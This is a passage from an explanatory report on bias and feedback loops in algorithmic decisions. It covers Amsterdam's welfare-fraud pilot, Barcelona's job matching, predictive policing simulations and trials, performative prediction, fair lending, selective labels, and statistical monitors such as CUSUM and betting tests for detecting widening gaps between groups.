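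Labels from earlier investigations could explain the original bias. If caseworkers had sent women and Dutch applicants for investigation on weaker grounds, those investigations would more often have found nothing. A model trained on the results would learn to treat similar applicants as low-risk and would flag relatively more men and non-Dutch people. However, the training labels did not change when the pilot began, so they can't explain the reversal by themselves.

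Reweighting is consistent with the direction of the change by nationality, because it raised the scores of applicants who resembled Western applicants in the training data. It could also have affected women indirectly, as it did parents, through inputs they shared with other groups. But the reweighted model had been balanced by nationality in testing, so either something else changed or the balance was partly due to chance. Running the original and reweighted models on the same pilot applications would help distinguish these explanations, though nobody would know the true outcome for people flagged only by the original model. Lighthouse obtained aggregate results for both versions and still described the deterioration as "difficult to attribute".

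The evidence therefore suggests that a badly set threshold caused the extra investigations, but it does not show what caused the reversal. An overcorrection by nationality combined with chance could plausibly explain it, as could an unmeasured change in the applicants.

### Whether the city should have tried again

Staged release arguably worked in this pilot. The test on past applications had missed the reversal, and the city found it after about 1,600 cases instead of years of routine use. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, told the journalists that finding a solution takes trial and error, and that mistakes are part of the process. In a pilot like this one, though, some of the harm from those mistakes falls on applicants. A silent trial, in which the model scored new applications while caseworkers made the decisions, could have measured many of the same differences without anyone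 being investigated because of the model.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that stopping was also a choice, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased. Weeks before the pilot ended, the city's executive had written to its auditors in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), agreeing with them that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but postponed it several times.

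Others conclude that governments should not build such models at all. De Zwart thought the idea was wrong however carefully the city carried it out, because it judges people by data about the past behaviour of others. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, policing and migration. It argues that nobody can reliably measure a person's risk of committing fraud, so developers have to use substitutes that reflect earlier discrimination, and that technical corrections can't fix this. Amnesty also wants governments to stop using these systems before any ban takes effect (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

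The pilot supports part of this argument, because a well-funded team that had consulted widely still could not show that its model treated people equally. But no pilot of this size could have given the city the certainty it demanded. Even if the model had wrongly flagged exactly 15% of 800 men and 15% of 800 women, a true gap of up to about 3.5 percentage points would have remained plausible. The city needed to decide beforehand how large a gap it would tolerate and how many applications it would take to detect a gap of that size.

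Amnesty objects to profiling itself, so no pilot result would answer its objection. If profiling were banned, caseworkers would still need a way to choose whom to investigate. Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every applicant's home, which avoided singling people out but subjected everyone to an intrusive check. The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit would allow profiling of welfare recipients, but only under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as sex.

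### Measuring the steps around the model in Barcelona

Amsterdam's bias figures measured only the first step, the decision to flag an application, and not whether the employees who handled flagged applications then reduced or increased the disparity. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, tried to follow a whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022.

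The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst chooses keywords and filters. TalentClue, a commercial platform, searches the database and returns a list of profiles. The analyst selects a shortlist, and the employer makes the final choice. Galdón-Clavell assessed the risks at all seven stages but could measure outcomes at only some of them. The agency kept no record of the analysts' keywords or the candidates the search excluded, and it did not systematically collect employers' decisions.

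Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those recorded as hired, so a check of the overall result would have found little difference. The hiring figure needs caution because employers' decisions were largely missing. The records of matching and shortlisting showed clearer disparities:

| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
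| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |

At the earlier matching stage, women's profiles were paired with vacancies whose minimum salary was on average €1,147 lower than for men. Galdón-Clavell also compared men and women within each of 20 sectors and found that women were paired with lower-paid vacancies in 15 of them. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0% of matched candidates but only 14.6% of those shortlisted.

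Shortlisting rates also differed by age and origin. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men. They shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of other EU citizens and 6.5% of people from outside the EU, though many records lacked a country of origin and the non-EU group was small. The data included no one aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The service may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

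These figures show where the disparities are but not what caused them. The data did not include candidates' skills or experience, so Galdón-Clavell could not compare equally qualified men and women, or separate the platform's effect from the analysts'. TalentClue did not disclose how its search ranked people.

The gap in shortlisting rates between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate correction. Part of this narrowing came from the fall in the overall shortlisting rate from about 18% to 9%, which would have halved the gap even if the ratio of women's rate to men's had stayed the same. But assuming equal numbers of men and women, women's rate also rose from roughly 0.7 to 0.87 of men's. To find out why that ratio rose, Barcelona Activa would need to start recording which keywords and filters its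 analysts use and whom each search leaves out.

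## Predictive policing and models that shape their own data

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur, so that a police department can send patrols there. The patrols then add to the records, which can create a feedback loop:

1. The department trains a model on recorded crime, which includes only crimes that someone reported or an officer discovered.
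2. The model ranks places by expected crime, and the department sends more patrols to those at the top.
3. Officers discover more crime where they patrol more, even if no more crime happens there.
4. The discoveries enter the record, and the department retrains the model on it.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated this process for drug crime in Oakland, California. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of artificial residents who match the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas around them.

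They then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, one of the largest American vendors at the time, for every day of 2011. The algorithm is adapted from earthquake models, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

That first run had no feedback loop because it assumed that extra patrols found no extra crime. The model only reproduced an imbalance already in the records. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent patrols, and fed the result into the next day's forecast. The gap between the predicted crime rates in the targeted places and elsewhere then kept growing. This shows what a loop would do if patrols found 20% more crime, but Lum and Isaac assumed that figure rather than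 measuring it.

### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) explained the loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn of red and black balls, with each colour representing recorded crimes in one of two districts. Each day the department draws a ball to decide where to send its only officer, then puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

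When both districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting record and luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share is equally likely, so there is a one-in-five chance that one of the districts ends up with more than 90% of the patrols.

The invented example below uses averages to leave out random variation. Two areas, East and West, have equal crime, but police patrolled East more heavily in the past, so the record contains 60 crimes there and 40 in West. The department divides 100 patrols a week between them in proportion to the recorded crimes, and one patrol in five finds a crime.

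In the first week, 60 patrols find 12 crimes in East and 40 find 8 in West. The record is now 72 to 48, which is still 60% to 40%. The same thing happens every week, so the original split never changes.

Ensign and colleagues' correction discounts crimes that police found because the model sent them to a district. The department keeps each discovered crime in the model's data with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other district. In the first week, it keeps on average 40% of East's 12 crimes and 60% of West's 8, or 4.8 from each district.

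| Week | Patrols to East, no correction | Crimes added, East / West | Patrols to East, with correction | Crimes added, East / West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 12 / 8 | 60 | 4.8 / 4.8 |
| 2 | 60 | 12 / 8 | 59 | 4.8 / 4.8 |
| 3 | 60 | 12 / 8 | 58 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| 10 | 60 | 12 / 8 | 55 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 12 / 8 | 51 | 5.0 / 5.0 |

The correction works slowly because the old records stay in the data.

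Unequal crime rates make the uncorrected loop worse. Ensign and colleagues proved that if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually receives every patrol. This can take a very long time. If the records start out equal and never expire, the first district's record would on average have to grow about 3.5 billion times over before the second received even 90% of patrols. The drift is much faster when old records drop out of the data, as they do in systems that train only on recent data.

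In simulations with Oakland data, where 1% of the balls disappeared each day, the urn moved towards sending all patrols to the busiest region. The corrected urn appeared to settle at the correct shares, which were 56.7% in one comparison and 61.0% in another. Allocations from PredPol's algorithm varied wildly from run to run, but fluctuated around the correct shares once the researchers had filtered its input data in the same way.

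### Reported crime and discovered crime

PredPol objected in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it excluded drug crime from its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys provide an independent comparison. She argued that any police data will over-represent some places because of where police patrol or who calls them.

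The objection is strong against the claim of a feedback loop but weaker against the charge of bias. Burglary victims usually call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby, so their reports don't depend directly on the forecast. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for records that combine such reports with crimes discovered by police. When the two are weighted equally, the formula gives a long-run share for Oakland's busiest region of about 60% instead of the correct 56.7%, and 66% instead of 61.0% in the other comparison. These errors are far smaller than a drift to 100%.

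But the formula assumes that residents of every district report the same proportion of crimes. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that police tended to accept middle-class complaints and reject those of white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) summarises a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports, with no feedback from patrols. The models still predicted too few hot spots in districts where people reported less crime. A department that relies on reports may therefore weaken the feedback loop but still leave some districts with too little protection.

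### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

The best evidence from actual patrols comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 target boxes, each 500 feet square. Either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst had chosen the boxes, at random, and officers did not know which. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, compared the arrests, adjusting one division's figures for an unequal number of days:

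| | Analyst's maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

Neither difference in ethnic make-up was statistically significant. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, which the researchers attribute to the algorithm picking places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and lower in the third.

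This is good evidence that the algorithm did not change who was arrested across the divisions, but the evidence is much weaker for the boxes, where the data are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall to a 17-point rise in the Black share of arrests. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have been biased themselves, and the researchers could not say whether arrests were biased under both. They had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. The Markup (2021) notes that PredPol's founders conducted the study.

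The trial also could not measure a feedback loop. The algorithm's and analysts' maps alternated at random from day to day, so crimes recorded under each method's maps presumably entered the data that the other used the next day. Detecting a loop would require separate areas that each used only one method for a long time.

### Ordinary hot-spot policing in Baltimore

Police sent patrols to places with high recorded crime long before they had forecasting software. Semsar and colleagues compared this practice, called hot-spot policing, with PredPol's algorithm in a 300-day simulation based on Baltimore's crime records. They used eight settings that varied the number of officers, the type of crime, and whether residents' reports entered the data. For hot-spot policing, they mapped crime density over either the past month or about a year.

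All three methods could develop a feedback loop. PredPol's algorithm had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings, and usually had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods. However, its patrols became more unevenly spread across neighbourhoods in every setting, while this happened in six settings with the one-month map and three with the longer map. On the first day, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in half the settings, but by the last day the longer map led in six of the eight. A short pilot could therefore have favoured a different method from a long one.

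The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. PredPol's algorithm shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods when it used records of aggravated assault, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used records of all crimes, so Oakland's result may not hold in other cities. The simulation also assumed that patrols never deter crime and that crime records are complete and accurate.

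### Use in 2025 and 2026

Predictive policing is still in use, though it remains disputed. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) describes forecasting places as a natural extension of hot-spot policing that holds promise if departments confirm that it works and add safeguards. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, writes that American police have also adopted AI for other work, such as drafting reports and sorting evidence.

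Some newer systems pick out people instead of places. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a 404 Media report that secretive Border Patrol units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If these units learn from what the stops turn up, they have no results for drivers the police didn't stop.

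### When repeated retraining settles down

Loops like these occur outside policing too. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome that it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. An owner who keeps retraining chooses each new model to fit the data that the last one produced:

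θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the smallest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model when

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model. The loss is the penalty for wrong predictions, γ is its minimum curvature, and β limits how abruptly its slope can change. Retraining settles on a stable model if the data shift little enough in response to each change in the model. Each round then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times what it was before.

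Suppose a lender charges more interest to groups with a higher predicted default rate, and each percentage point in the predicted rate raises the actual rate by half a point. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5, so the condition holds. Without this effect, 5% of group A and 10% of group B would default. The lender first predicts 10% for group B, but 15% default. It retrains and predicts 15%, and then 17.5% default. With further retraining, the default rate approaches 20% for group B and 10% for group A.

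The stable model is perfectly calibrated for both groups, but the gap in defaults has doubled from 5 to 10 points, and the lender's prices caused half of the current gap. The theorem doesn't address fairness, because the loss measures only prediction errors. A stable model can also predict poorly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model has the largest error of all when each model is evaluated on the data it produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, likewise note that stability and optimality do not generally imply each other, though the two can be close under stronger conditions.

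The example of East and West is on the boundary. If the department retrained on only the latest week, forecasting 60% of crime in one area would lead to 60% of recorded crime there, and forecasting 90% would lead to 90%. The data shift by as much as the forecast does, so ε is 1. Any division of patrols would be stable, and retraining would never move patrols towards an equal split.

Many real decisions use a threshold, which can prevent stability altogether. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out that the data can then jump after a tiny change in the model. For example, suppose patrols go to a district only when the crime forecast is high, and deter all crime while they are there. After a high forecast, crime stops, so the retrained model forecasts little crime. The patrols then leave, crime returns and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

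### Fair lending that lowers credit scores

A rule that equalises decisions today can also harm people later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) showed that lending rules that satisfy common fairness criteria can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than lending purely for profit would.

The lender from the first section can illustrate this, in the scenario where 400 of group B's 1,000 applicants have a steady income, compared with 600 in group A. As before, 80% of people with a steady income repay, and 30% of people without one do. Suppose that repaying raises a person's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100.

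| Lending rule | Approved in group B | Repay / default | Average change in group B's credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income only | 400 | 320 / 80 | +8.0 |
| Same selection rate as group A | 600 | 380 / 220 | −3.0 |
| Same true-positive rate as group A | 667 | 400 / 267 | −6.7 |

Both fairness rules increase lending to group B, but most of the additional borrowers default. Either rule would pass a fairness test on the day of the decision, which would not detect the fall in scores a year or two later.

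The result depends on the numbers. If a default lowered a score by only 50 points, group B's average score would rise under all three rules. If the model underestimated how many people without a steady income would repay, more lending could help them. Access to credit may also benefit borrowers even when it lowers their scores. A lender would need to track borrowers' later scores to find out which of these situations applies. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) proposes using such a measure of later effects as a constraint when training the model.

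### Why accuracy checks miss a loop

The forecast for East and West predicts that 60% of recorded crime will occur in East, and every week 60% does. A department that compared forecasts with records would find no error, although its patrols were 10 percentage points away from the correct split. Dividing the crimes patrols discovered by the number of patrols in each district would expose the problem, because the rate is one crime for every five patrols in both. To calculate this rate, the department must record where its patrols went and which crimes they discovered themselves.

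Loans and investigations have the related problem of selective labels, where earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. Amsterdam's Smart Check, for example, was trained only on applicants whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) explains that testing a model only on cases with a known outcome can therefore misstate its performance.

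The lender's original figures show how large the uncertainty can be. It approved 540 members of group B, of whom 432 repaid, and declined 460. The true-positive rate for group B was therefore between 48%, if all 460 would have repaid, and 100%, if none would have. For group A the range is 55% to 100%, so the lender can't tell from its records which group the model treated worse. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can determine such disparities from selective labels without further assumptions.

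Analysts usually assume that declined applicants would have behaved like approved ones with the same recorded data. This assumption fails if the decision-maker knew something that the data omit. For example, a judge who has seen the defendant may know something that was not recorded. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then provide only a range of possible estimates for how the declined applicants would have behaved.

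### Random checks

A random check provides the missing outcomes without relying on the model. Suppose the lender gives loans to 46 of group B's 460 declined applicants, chosen at random, and 14 repay. This suggests that about 140 of the 460 would have repaid, which gives a true-positive rate of 76%, with a plausible range of roughly 68% to 85%. The check narrows the range from 52 percentage points to 17, but 32 borrowers default. Those defaults also damage the borrowers' credit, so a lender might keep the loans small or promise not to report defaults.

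Cases to check have to be drawn at random. If staff choose them because of the model's scores, ordinary averages can stay wrong however many cases they check, as *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) proved for a system that combines automatic scores with human audits. Recording each case's chance of selection and weighting the case accordingly corrects this, so a case with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) recommends random audits for deciding whether to release a change to a language-model system without a live experiment. The developer can't tell from releases that skipped the experiment whether the rule for skipping is reliable, so it should run experiments on a random fraction of the releases the rule would exempt.

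Ensign and colleagues note that an officer who went to a random district each day would learn the true crime rates. A department that assigned 10 of its 100 weekly patrols by coin toss would send about 260 random patrols a year to each of East and West, enough to estimate how often patrols find crime to within about 5 percentage points. Distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 11% would take about 15,000 random patrols in each district. Random patrols also find only crime that is visible from the street, so the department would still need victim surveys for offences such as domestic violence.

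In medicine, random checks may not be possible because they would mean withholding or imposing treatment. In the 2026 study of selective labels in neurology, experts instead judged how patients would have recovered with different treatment. These judgements are an imperfect substitute, since the experts may share the assumptions of the doctors who made the original decisions.

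## Statistical alarms for a widening gap between groups

Suppose a lender decides 500 applications a month from each of two groups and approves about half of them. Even if its model treats the groups exactly alike, chance alone gives the gap in their approval rates a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5/500 + 0.5 × 0.5/500) ≈ 0.032, or about 3 percentage points

The lender could apply the Z-test from the advertising experiments to each month's figures and sound an alarm whenever the gap exceeded 6.2 points. If nothing is wrong, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, over twelve independent monthly tests, and 84% over three years.

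A *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% by the number of tests. For twelve tests, this raises the limit to 9.1 points and brings the year's chance of a false alarm back to about 5%. The higher limit also makes real changes harder to detect. If a true gap of 6 points opened, the original test would detect it in about 47% of months and the corrected test in 17%. The lender must also know in advance how many tests it will run, which is difficult for a model that may stay in use for years.

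### Drift checks on the inputs

Many organisations monitor a model's inputs instead of its decisions. Lenders have a practical reason to do so, which *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) mentions: they usually don't know yet whether recent applicants will repay. Their standard measure is the *population stability index* (PSI):

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the reference population in category i, such as an income band, and qᵢ is that category's share of the current population. The index is zero if no share has changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out a common rule of thumb that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper threshold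 at 0.2.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic* compares two distributions without sorting people into bands:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

F(x) is the share of the reference population with a value of x or less, and G(x) is the corresponding share of the current population. D is the largest difference between the two curves.

The lender from the first section shows how poorly these measures can track a disparity. Its only input is whether an applicant has a steady income. The first two rows below are drift scenarios from that section. In the third, a strong labour market raises the share of applicants with a steady income by 25 percentage points in both groups.

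| Change | Selection-rate gap | Gap in true-positive rates | PSI | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steady incomes in group B | 6 → 20 points | 4.2 → 16.0 points | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Same incomes, but group B repays less often | 6 → 6 points | 4.2 → 7.6 points | 0 | 0 |
| More steady incomes in both groups | 6 → 6 points | 4.2 → 2.9 points | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The PSI is lowest where the disparities grew and highest where neither disparity grew. Calculating it for group B alone would hardly help, because in the first row it would be 0.08, still below 0.1. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on 2,000 old and 2,000 new applicants would flag any D above about 0.04, so it would detect the first change, miss the second and also flag the third.

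The PSI's rule of thumb also ignores the number of people and categories. With ten categories and 200 people in each sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring cycles, found that the PSI often gave false alarms in batches of fewer than about 200. The index is infinite if a category contains people in one sample and nobody in the other.

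*What Changed?* (2026) compared drift detectors on artificial data streams. A detector that used only inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Detectors that used the model's errors raised false alarms when only the inputs had changed and the model needed no retraining. The study's own monitor, which checks both inputs and errors, made neither mistake, but the test covered only a few simple kinds of stream. An owner who cares about a gap between groups should measure that gap directly and use input checks to help explain it.

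### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, carries evidence forward from one observation to the next:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gapₜ − tolerance − slack)

C starts at zero. The tolerance is the largest gap that the owner accepts, and the slack is a small extra margin for noise. The monitor sounds an alarm when C passes a chosen level. Because C can't fall below zero, a run of good months can't push it so low that it hides a later problem.

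Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, used a tolerance of 0.10, a slack of 0.01 and an alarm level of 0.10. With these settings, a steady gap of 0.14 adds 0.03 to the running total C at each observation. C reaches 0.09 after the third observation and 0.12 after the fourth, which triggers the alarm. A steady gap of 0.20 would trigger it at the second observation and one of 0.12 at the eleventh, while a steady gap of 0.11 or less would never trigger it.

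That calculation has no noise in it. With 500 decisions per group a month, the measured gap moves by about 3 points from month to month, so C sometimes passes the alarm level when the true gap is acceptable. Two quantities describe how a monitor behaves under noise. The *average run length* is the average time between false alarms when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time from a real change to the alarm. These are approximate values for the lender:

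| Alarm level | Months between false alarms (true gap 0.10) | Delay if the gap is 0.14 | Delay if the gap is 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15 | 2.4 months | 5 months |
| 0.10 | 58 | 4.0 months | 9 months |
| 0.15 | 186 | 5.7 months | 14 months |

A higher alarm level reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay before a real change is detected. The method's advantage over separate monthly tests is modest for large changes and greater for small ones. If the lender set a monthly test to give one false alarm every 58 months, the test would take about 5 months to find a gap of 0.14 and more than 14 months to find a gap of 0.12.

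### What the 2026 tests found

Narla applied the method to 21 combinations of model and dataset, after adjusting each model to equalise selection rates. The data were real, but Narla simulated the drift, which moved each gap 60% of the way back to its size before the adjustment. The monitor flagged nine models within two steps of deployment, because the adjustment had never brought their gaps below 0.10. It flagged five others seven or eight steps into the simulated drift, though all five used the same law-school data. It never flagged the remaining seven, including one whose gap peaked near 0.13 but did not stay high long enough to trigger an alarm. The nine early alarms may be the more useful result, since some of those models had improved and a single audit might have missed them.

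Roy and colleagues measured false alarms and delays on synthetic patients. They divided each simulated stream into windows of 1,200 patients and tracked the gap in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and those with Medicaid or no insurance. After 20 windows, they made the model miss more cases in the second group. They tested several alarm levels, each a multiple of the gap's normal variation, and ran each setting 48 times.

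| Alarm level | Shifts detected | Average delay, if detected | False alarms | Windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × normal variation | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 × normal variation | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 × normal variation | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

At the middle setting, the faulty model scored about 3,000 patients before the alarm. The delay column understates the drawback of a strict setting, because the average leaves out every shift that the monitor missed. Neither study shows how often such a monitor would find drift in a real deployment.

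### Testing by betting

An auditor may want to look at the evidence after every decision, not once a month. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed a test that allows this. It follows the fortunes of an imaginary gambler who bets that the model treats the groups differently:

1. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Before each pair of decisions, one from each group, the gambler chooses a stake λ between −½ and ½ using only earlier decisions. A positive stake is a bet on group A, and a negative one is a bet on group B.
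3. The auditor sees the two decisions and updates the wealth.
4. The auditor sounds an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the alarm comes at 20.

The update is:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ × (aₜ − bₜ))

Here aₜ is 1 if the applicant from group A gets a loan and 0 if not, and bₜ is defined the same way for group B. With a stake of 0.2, the gambler's wealth rises by 20% when only the applicant from group A gets a loan, falls by 20% when only the applicant from group B does, and does not change otherwise.

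If both groups have the same approval rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the average wealth stays at 1. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, 36% of pairs produce a gain and 16% a loss. The wealth then typically reaches 20 after about 100 pairs. If the rates were 60% and 54%, it would take about 820 pairs, even with the best fixed stake. Chugg and colleagues adjust the stake as evidence comes in, and proved that the expected time to an alarm grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

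The auditor may check the results after every decision because no system of betting or stopping can raise the average wealth in a fair game above its starting value of 1. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were 10%, a gambler who stopped there would have an average wealth of at least 0.10 × 20 = 2, which is impossible. The chance therefore can't exceed 1 in 20, however often the auditor checks. This result is *Ville's inequality*. A series of ordinary tests has no such limit, because every new test adds another chance of error.

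Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated standard tests on credit, census and insurance data. In the few cases where uncorrected standard tests raised an alarm sooner than the betting test, their false-alarm rate was above 50%. Corrected standard tests were usually slower than the betting test. In one experiment, the researchers simulated drift by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test kept its false-alarm rate below the chosen limit, while even the corrected standard tests sometimes exceeded theirs.

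The basic test checks whether the gap is exactly zero, and few real models would pass it indefinitely. An auditor can instead subtract a tolerance from each observed difference. Detection time then depends on how far the gap exceeds the tolerance, so detecting a 14-point gap with a 10-point tolerance takes about as long as detecting a 4-point gap with none. That is roughly twelve times as long as detecting the 14-point gap with no tolerance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports the same difficulty with a different sequential test, in which the auditor can declare a model compliant, declare a violation or keep collecting data. When a model's gap was close to the tolerance, the auditor often reached neither verdict within a realistic number of queries.

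These alarms can also miss a temporary gap. Chugg and colleagues guarantee an eventual alarm only if the gap persists from some point onwards. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which uses a similar method to monitor calibration, warns that brief drift may produce a late alarm or none. Its monitor is also insensitive at the start of a deployment, when it has few observations. In one test, it detected 96% of changes that affected only part of the data, but after an average of 1,919 observations.

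### Many groups, small groups and overlapping groups

Two sexes, five age bands and four ethnic groups make 40 combinations. If a lender tested each of them every month at the 5% level, it should expect two false alarms a month. In a betting test, the lender can apply the Bonferroni correction by running one gambler per group and raising the level of wealth that triggers an alarm from 20 to 40 × 20 = 800. This delays detection less than the 40-fold increase suggests, because wealth grows exponentially once there is a real gap.

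The correction uses only the richest gambler's wealth and leaves out moderate evidence from the others. In *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing*, Bharti, Pal and Sulam (2026) studied two ways of combining the gamblers' evidence. Averaging their wealth works well when the model fails a few groups. Multiplying it works much faster when the model fails most groups, but can take very long to detect a gap that affects only one group among many. They recommend splitting the starting money between the two methods. In simulations with 250 groups, the split was nearly as fast as the better method in each case. It also raised the alarm early on a real medical-image model whose predictions were biased for eight of ten types of image. The alarm shows that at least one group has a problem, but the auditor still has to find out which.

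When groups overlap, the gamblers' results are related, because a decision about a Black woman counts towards the results for Black people, women and Black women. The results can still be averaged, but multiplying them would require the evidence from each group to be independent.

Very small groups can badly distort a measured gap. Narla's test data on criminal defendants included seven Asian people and one Native American. Across all groups, the largest gap in selection rates under one model rose from 0.545 to 0.714 after the adjustment. Among groups of at least 30 people, it fell from 0.385 to 0.187. A monitor that included every group would have reported a successful correction as a failure.

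A minimum group size prevents errors from small samples but can hide a real disparity. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested a monitoring service on American income data with a minimum of 500 people per group. The rule excluded two racial groups, of 311 and 271 people, and the reported gap fell from 0.330 to 0.288. Samples of about 300 still carry information, although the service's developers describe the exclusion as removing noise. If the rule is always applied, the smallest groups are never monitored. Pooling several months of data, or reporting a wide uncertainty range for small groups, would avoid this.

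A monitor should also report the smallest gap it could have detected. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, error rates differed by 11 points between age groups, yet the difference was not statistically significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest group had so few patients with the disease that the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more. Their test would detect a 5-point gap 9% of the time with 500 patients per group and 73% of the time with 8,000. Their smallest combined group, Black patients without insurance, had 30 patients.

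### Monitors that update after every event

Computer scientists check the behaviour of aircraft and networks with *runtime monitors*, programs that track a system while it operates and report whether it follows a written rule. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to feedback loops. After every loan decision, their monitor estimates the current gap between two groups' average credit scores, without access to the bank's model.

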